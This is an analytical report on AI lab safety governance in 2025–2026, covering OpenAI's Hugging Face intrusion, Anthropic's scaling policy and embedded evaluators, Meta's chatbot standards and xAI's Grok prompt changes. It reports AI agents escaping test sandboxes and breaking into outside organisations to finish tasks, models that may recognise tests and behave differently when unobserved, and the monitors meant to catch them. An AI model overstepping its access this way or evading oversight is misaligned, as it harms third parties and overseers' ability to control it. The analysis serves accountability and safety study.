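David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, acknowledged in an interview with Scott Simon that the company got where it is by trying out many models, and that this trial and error worked for chatbots (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He thinks agents need far more redundancy than the company needed even a few months earlier, because they take actions in the world.

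Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes the former employee's complaint that OpenAI "springs from one launch to the next". He gives the example of an airline mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box, but whose flight is still safe because other checks catch the mistake. He does not think the labs have comparable checks. He also argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single nuclear meltdown.

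Robinson also argues that redundancy may not be enough, because a model may become better at escaping from sandboxes than people are at building them. Safety would then depend on the model behaving well when nobody was watching. Robinson fears that models can recognise a test and behave differently outside it, so good test results would prove little. Nuclear plants do not have this problem, because their valves cannot detect an inspection and change how they work.

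The events of 27 June fit Robinson's mechanic example well. The people on call made one judgment that let the test continue, and nobody seems to have checked it. OpenAI's many sandboxes had a similar weakness, since they all depended on the same package store and one flaw could affect them together. In its report, OpenAI now calls for several independent controls at every stage, which is close to what Robinson wants.

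Nuclear power is a less comforting model than Robinson implies. Davis-Besse also had several layers of protection, and people at each layer got used to the rust. Copying the layers would not ensure that OpenAI's staff act on an odd reading. Robinson calls the problem cultural, but when the interviewer asked about rules, he wanted governments to expect redundancy. This is sensible, since a government can check whether a restart needs a second person's approval much more easily than it can check a company's attitude.

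According to Tom's Hardware, he also said he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that this was next to impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving. He cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Authority to stop the work is of little use if the switch fails, which is a good reason to test it in drills.

### OpenAI's defence and the question of blame

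At the DealBook Summit in November, Altman called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake but defended iterative deployment. He argued that some risks appear only when a system is used in real conditions. Greg Brockman recalled a debate, before OpenAI first sold access to its models, over whether to keep systems from the outside world until they were finished. He called that approach "the most frightening world possible" and did not want to be the person who switched on such a system without having tried weaker ones, according to Infobae's account in Spanish.

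This is a reasonable argument for releasing weak models before strong ones, but it does not fit this incident very well. The research model was not on sale, and it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers. In OpenAI's early experiments, the system that reviews customers' agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company had learned useful lessons from deployment but had not applied them in its research environment. To learn from small failures, it also had to treat them as failures, and it did not do so in May or June.

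Brockman agreed that models had become capable enough to force a large change of culture at OpenAI and across the industry. Altman said the company had moved 25% of its product engineers to security for its first "security sprint". A more bureaucratic company would have struggled to do this so quickly. Calvin French-Owen admired the same flexibility when he worked at OpenAI. After the sprint ends, however, someone must still do the dull checking every week.

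Calling an AI "rogue" can also draw attention away from the people in charge. Agents broke into Hugging Face, but people turned off the safeguards, gave many agents one login, let the test continue and restarted it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes roughly this view. His lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards, and Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the attack the "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture.

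The suit describes the attack as one of about 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, as reported in SGGP's Vietnamese news article *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 of the cases public. These are allegations, and a company that searches its logs harder will find more incidents. The number of undisclosed cases is more damaging than the total, because OpenAI chose what to disclose. OpenAI has separately said that it notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access linked to its systems.

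OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Those disclosures support him on how hard the problem is, but they do not excuse the restart on 7 July, which OpenAI decided on alone.

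By 5 July OpenAI had good evidence that its agents would break into systems to finish a task, so it could have foreseen another escape, though the particular victim was hard to predict. "Predictable" may still be too strong a word for the attack itself. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, and some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown.

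Blaming whoever was on call in June would be unfair, because they had no clear rule and perhaps no authority to stop the test. It would be more reasonable to hold accountable the executive who ran the testing programme, or the one who set its deadlines. The report refers to staff only as responders, on-call staff, teams and leaders, which by Rickover's standard would mean nobody was responsible.

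### Teams, pauses and new rules since July

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team within days of disclosing the attack. The team assessed the risks of OpenAI's models and worked on ways to reduce them, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. On 18 August, The Next Web added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which had described the work as now split across existing teams.

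The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a team. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams, in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Safety specialists placed in the teams that build models learn about problems earlier, but they then work for the managers whose plans they may need to oppose. This arrangement merges the second of the three lines of defence into the first.

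Leadership of the Preparedness team has been unstable. Aleksander Mądry led it until July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led it until the spring of 2025. Dylan Scandinaro took over in February 2026, about five months before the team's reported break-up, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). The chair of the Safety Advisory Group also changes every year, while the director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years.

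OpenAI had also disbanded other teams that did related work, first Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that it then disbanded a seven-person mission alignment team earlier in 2026. Joshua Achiam, who led that team, became "chief futurist" and later wrote the reply to Robinson that conceded much of the criticism.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities. Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that the company was tightening its safeguards because its models were getting better at hacking. The old framework could not take the place of a rule about when to stop an internal test. The new one will matter most if it covers models OpenAI does not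 plan to release.

In September an agent in a training run again got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The whole response took less than a week, compared with nearly eight weeks between the first sighting in May and the first shutdown in July. The faster response suggests that OpenAI had learned something, although the whole industry was watching by September, which made a pause easier to propose.

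OpenAI published a fuller account of its precautions on 18 November. It now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, and accepts that isolated environments alone cannot contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later as a sign that models would use forbidden means to solve hard tasks. This change affects who needs to respond, because a security team can fix a network vulnerability but cannot retrain a model.

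### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. After the three protested publicly, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for that. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the leaders also promise to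 be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the stated reasons a pretext and invited OpenAI to send him its specific concerns.

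The three also wrote to OpenAI's oversight groups, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators into the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. They also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings would frighten their former colleagues into silence. OpenAI replied that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

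Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Labs have secrets that employees should not pass on, including details that could help attackers, and OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish. The researchers may equally have done what their jobs required and annoyed somebody powerful. Even a justified dismissal can discourage others if they cannot tell which action led to it. Someone assigned to help outside investigators needs a written list of what they may share, because otherwise every helpful answer could harm their career. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but it has not said which of them Korbak broke.

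The Safety and Security Committee could order an outside review of the three dismissals, as the board did after Altman's. It could then publish whether the evidence supports the dismissals without revealing the information itself.

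## Anthropic, 2023 to 2026: a written scaling policy and the officer who answers for it

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had no clear rule for when a test must stop. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause work on a model if the safeguards were not ready, and had made one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026.

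### Thresholds and safeguards

The original policy was a series of if-then rules that matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. Each set was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL, after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, would need the ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous answers. If Anthropic could not put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release.

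Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set four thresholds and separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
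| New chemical or biological weapons | Help expert teams cause far more damage than COVID-19 did | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |
| Sabotage | Use its access inside an AI company or government to make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how staff monitor it |
| Automated research | Compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | Log and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects and publish the results |

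The standard for the industry is much higher. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its rivals do not.

### Who decides and who can object

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and on any riskier ones it uses internally. Under version 3.0, each report goes through four steps:

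1. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak reasoning.
3. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with the models.
4. They send their decision, the report and the reviewers' comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. But they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create. This extra check is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument.

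The officer also interprets the policy, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports of breaches. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He also held it in the policy's first year, before another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over in October 2024.

Anthropic's policy makes one officer accountable, as Rickover would have wanted, but gives him no protection from dismissal and, unlike the director of Naval Reactors, no fixed term. His independence depends partly on his being a co-founder, which makes him harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. Co-founders also presumably own many of the company's shares, which gives them a reason to want its models on sale.

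Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give outsiders some power over the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees would have no financial stake and would choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could still change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The board must consult the Trust before changing the scaling policy, but does not need the Trust's approval.

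Version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust some new powers in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief them regularly. Such powers could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they depended on Sam Altman for information about safety reviews.

Staff who use Anthropic's anonymous channel to report a breach can choose a recipient who does not work for the officer. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, but Anthropic does not have to tell the public about any of them. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

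In early 2026 the company added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Someone in the position of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May could use it without first deciding that a colleague had broken a rule. Staff with ordinary clearance can also read the full Risk Reports and check whether the public version leaves out something important.

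### How Anthropic released Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Under the policy then in force, staff tested the model and wrote a report on its capabilities, with criticism from colleagues and advice from outside experts. The tests raised concern about biological weapons. Kaplan told TIME that someone might be able to use such a model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. But staff had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

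The decision belonged to Amodei and Kaplan, who was then the officer. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, NBC New York's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures* reports. It decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not need them.

The policy seems to have worked well here, since the company added more protection when staff did not know whether the model was dangerous. But outsiders can see only the result, not whether anyone inside argued for waiting longer.

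Eight days before the release, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard a little easier to meet by dropping the requirement to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick the public version into helping them. That may well be right, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic was about to have to meet the standard for the first time.

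The pledge to pause had also become less absolute by then. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

### How the promises changed

In October 2024, a year after the first version, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its own rules:

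- Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the tasks that the policy named for measuring how well a model works alone, which arguably required a change to the policy first.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one field, staff had not designed the tests to show the margin the policy called for, a sixfold gap in scale between the current model and the danger threshold.

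Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The weak tests seem the most serious, because a test that fails to show all a model can do makes the model look safer than it is. The company began tracking these gaps. It dealt with the other three mainly by changing or clarifying the rules, for example extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often when they could have been improving their tests.

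Adler and Borys would count this as a good sign, since people who can repair a bad procedure are more likely to use it. Diane Vaughan's account of the space shuttle is a reason for caution, because NASA's reviewers also had a reasonable explanation each time they accepted more damage. Anthropic still deserves credit for the admission, since few companies publish a list of their own missed deadlines, especially deadlines missed by days.

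In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a larger commitment with less notice. It had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what the next danger looked like before building towards it. About seven weeks after dropping the commitment, it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered the tests that would give warning of those capabilities, and the new policy did not include those tests. The change appeared in a marked-up copy of the policy but not on the main page about the policy's history.

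Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. It replaced the old policy's binary trigger with more flexible responses, according to Semafor. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

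Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead over everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if several labs are close together and one of Anthropic's competitors lacks strong safety measures. That could easily be the usual situation, since Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

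Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The company gave up its pledge just as the pledge was becoming more likely to constrain it, though the timing does not prove a motive.

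### Can a company bind itself?

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who helped develop the idea of such policies, defended early and imperfect ones in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He thought nobody yet knew enough to write good commitments, but models might become dangerous before the science matured. He argued that companies should therefore publish what they had, try to follow it and improve it, and that governments could later build on whatever worked. The if-then form also requires little of a company as long as its models stay harmless. Karnofsky has a personal interest in Anthropic, since he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, and he joined the company in early 2025.

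An example from nuclear power supports his argument: engineers rewrote poor emergency procedures after Three Mile Island. Holding Anthropic to every test it named in 2023 would similarly have required its staff to keep using tasks they soon thought inferior.

Critics accept that rules need to change, but object that a company free to change them whenever it likes has not made a commitment. An Anthropic board member, quoted by Semafor, wrote that the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him up because he knows he will beg them to let him go. Similarly, a pledge to pause is most useful when rivals are racing ahead, which is when executives will most want to drop it.

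Anthropic's executives propose changes to the scaling policy, its board approves them, and the company may publish them on the day they take effect. It published eight versions between September 2023 and the end of May 2026, four of them in the last four months. US nuclear plants can also change their procedures, but a utility needs the regulator's approval to change the terms of its licence. Requiring the Trust's consent, or a few months' notice before any loosening, would let Anthropic keep revising the policy as it learns, while making it harder to weaken the policy in a hurry.

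California law gives the state some power to enforce companies' safety frameworks, but Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, this shows a company can submit one text for the law and keep another "for real".

Amodei (2026) relies more on reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. This could put pressure on Anthropic too, since people who joined for a promise may leave if the company drops it. thezvi worries that candidates praise a practice partly because they want the job and think Anthropic wants to hear it. Candidates may do the same in an interview about values.

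### Three organisations broken into

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company declined to name. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the breaches dated back to April and involved three different models. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

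It is unclear from published reports who set up the tests or who was supposed to check that the models could not reach real targets. METR does not appear to have published an investigation of these breaches like the one it carried out at OpenAI with Redwood Research.

Even so, the known facts point to a failure of organisation. In a test of hacking ability, the model is meant to attack things, so safety depends on people making sure it can reach only the intended targets. Somebody got this wrong, any check that existed did not catch the error, and up to three months passed before Anthropic told the public. A spoken check before the test began, like the surgeons' pause before the first cut, might have caught it.

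Finding the harmful runs afterwards was much harder. If one run hit each organisation, 3 of the 141,000 runs were harmful. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic had to search the whole collection, and OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted it to look.

The scaling policy was little help. Version 3.0 had detailed procedures for judging whether a model was too dangerous, but no specific rule on how to isolate a test. It also included a plan, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", for AI to scan the records of all critical development work. That plan was tied to the policy's threshold for automated research, which the company did not think it had reached. OpenAI's framework had a similar gap, and both companies discovered their gaps in the same month.

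Anthropic described its response on 31 August. It paused some training, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports, and it had made three other changes:

- A new system scans a model's actions as it works. If the model seems to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment, the system ends the task and alerts a person, according to Fortune (2026).
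- The company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems.
- About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job.

The cut in internet traffic is probably the most dependable of these, because it works even if nobody recognises what a model is doing. The scanner has an advantage over OpenAI's original arrangements because it does not need someone on call to decide whether to interrupt a colleague's test, but it can still miss attacks unlike those its designers anticipated.

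The criteria for returning to product work are the closest thing to a pass mark in what Anthropic has disclosed about its staff, although they applied to teams, not individuals. Fortune reports that the engineers began transferring in April, which was well before the disclosure and in the same month as the earliest breaches.

### Outside evaluators with a desk in the office

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that AI companies had to slow down, and he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that the evaluators would have continuing access like an employee's, including to offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could investigate incidents, examine how the company trains its models and publish their findings, subject to limited restrictions on confidential material.

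Anthropic already had some experience of outside review. In May, METR (2026) had published its assessment of part of the company's February Risk Report and an updated assessment that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR promised another review if the final text differed significantly.

On 18 September Anthropic picked the consulting firm Accenture as its first announced embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, though it said the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

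Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's success. Under an earlier partnership, the two companies formed a joint business group to sell services based on Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with AI companies, a condition Accenture does not meet.

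Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and Enron collapsed the following year. US law has since barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Accenture has a large staff and knows how big organisations work, so its findings could still be useful to Anthropic's managers, but those findings should carry less weight with the public.

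METR, which joined in October, is a better fit. Six of its employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

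| Level | Evaluator named | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | A narrow question, such as one chapter of a Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | None | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3 | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. METR pays for its own part of the work and says it takes no money from AI companies, though they have given it free use of their models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

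Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators, whereas a regulator sends bank examiners. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both first sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. thezvi thinks the access still falls short of the original promise, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

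A separate METR study, published on 5 November, is an example of what such access can reveal. METR used about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

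That is uncomfortably close to the policy's threshold for automated research, which is about AI compressing two years of progress into one. METR's finding does not show that Anthropic has crossed it, because AI accounts for only part of the acceleration. But METR compared the past year with 2023 to 2025, when progress was probably faster than the 2018–2024 average the policy uses.

McCandlish, who as officer helps to make this judgment, replied that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say by how much. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions kept METR from publishing its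 more detailed estimates of the acceleration, which outsiders would need to check his judgment.

### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

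Anthropic also set itself a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research on future ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The aim is to stop a new model from immediately helping to build its successor, which could make progress too fast for people to follow.

Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If new models arrive about every 110 days, a 14-day wait takes up 13% of the gap between them, and his would take up 55% to 82%. He said Anthropic might lengthen the period over time.

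The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Moving senior people is stronger evidence of its commitment to safety than publishing a policy, because Anthropic loses their work on the next product.

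Six weeks could be half of a three-month lead, so the delay was a real concession. Investors did not seem to mind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day. A single day's trading proves little, but it does not support the common claim that investors will punish any lab that slows down.

Amodei presented the delay as a recent company decision, not a requirement of the scaling policy. Anthropic had dropped its written duty to pause in February, and since April the policy had explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it saw fit. Its choice to delay in November without that duty suggests that its leaders' judgment mattered more than the rule did, and they can reverse such a decision just as easily as they made it.

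Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out.

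## Meta, xAI and Google, 2025 and 2026: approved rules, bypassed reviews and outside contractors

OpenAI had no clear rule for stopping a test, and Anthropic dropped its rule on pausing. The relevant departments at Meta had approved a long, detailed set of rules for its chatbots, but some of the rules were indefensible. Reuters obtained the rules and reported on them in August 2025.

### Meta's chatbot standards

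Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained Meta's assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters report that Dawn carried as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*.

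Meta's standards allowed a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let it compliment a child's looks, and Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* mentions an example involving an eight-year-old. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that the standards did forbid describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Other passages let chatbots demean people because of their race.

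Gizmodo reports that the standards set out what was allowable, which did not have to be "ideal or even preferable". This may help to explain how such a rule came about. People who grade a chatbot's answers need to know exactly where the limit is, so the writers had to separate bad answers from worse ones, and they labelled the less bad ones "acceptable". A reviewer who checked only whether the limit was clear could have approved the rule without asking whether a chatbot should give answers close to that limit.

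Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Meta that the company had changed nothing until the report came out. Reuters puts the change slightly earlier, but in both accounts an outsider prompted it. Meta told Reuters that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". According to PC Gamer, it did not comment on the rule about demeaning people. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them.

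If the examples contradicted Meta's policies, staff had two conflicting sets of written rules, and a contractor grading answers would probably have followed the one with worked examples. Written rules get people to act alike, so they can spread a mistake as efficiently as good judgment. But because this rule was written down, a reporter could obtain it, and Meta could not plausibly blame a contractor for misunderstanding an informal norm.

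Outsiders do not know who read which page, so they can only infer what would have prevented the rule. An examination would probably have made no difference, because the people who approved the standards included lawyers and an ethicist, and seeing what was wrong took no special knowledge. Training might have taught reviewers to read for harm as well as clarity. It seems more promising to make one named person responsible for everything concerning children, with the power to block a rule, because when several departments approve 200 pages together, each can assume that another has read the worst page.

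Such an owner might still have been overruled. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. Child safety staff objected in the messages to romantic chatbots involving minors. The state says Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected stricter limits. Meta says the messages show that he wanted explicit chatbots kept away from younger users.

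### Grok's instructions at xAI

Staff at xAI bypassed a review. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on the social network X. It uses a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary English that the model receives before it replies. An engineer can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, and the change can affect every later answer.

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change. Babuschkin's explanation shows the weakness of relying on informal norms, because new employees can have access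 to the prompt before they have learned those norms.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI again blamed an "unauthorized modification". This time the company said someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In a code review, a second engineer reads a change before it goes live. xAI therefore had this check by May, but at least one person could still bypass it.

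xAI did not name that person. It also did not say what had happened to the staff involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the change came from a careless junior engineer or from somebody whom colleagues were reluctant to question.

The company promised three controls:

- It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. IT-Online quotes this part of the statement.
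- It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- It would have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock, to catch problems that automated systems missed.

DiResta, who studies online manipulation, thought publishing the prompts could be useful, or could be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". She also wanted audit trails, and disclosure whenever a company adjusts a model by hand because of the news, a regulator or an executive's decision. These additions matter because the prompt xAI uploads to GitHub may not be the one Grok is using, and it does not show who asked for a change.

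The controls were seriously tested less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. Publishing Grok's instructions helped a little, because readers could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line, but its apology mainly blamed an update that had brought old instructions back into use, including one to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The update was active for 16 hours, which casts some doubt on whether a team was watching around the clock.

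xAI did not claim that anyone had skipped the review in July. The second control may therefore have held. In that case, either the reviewers approved a harmful update or nobody thought this kind of update needed their approval.

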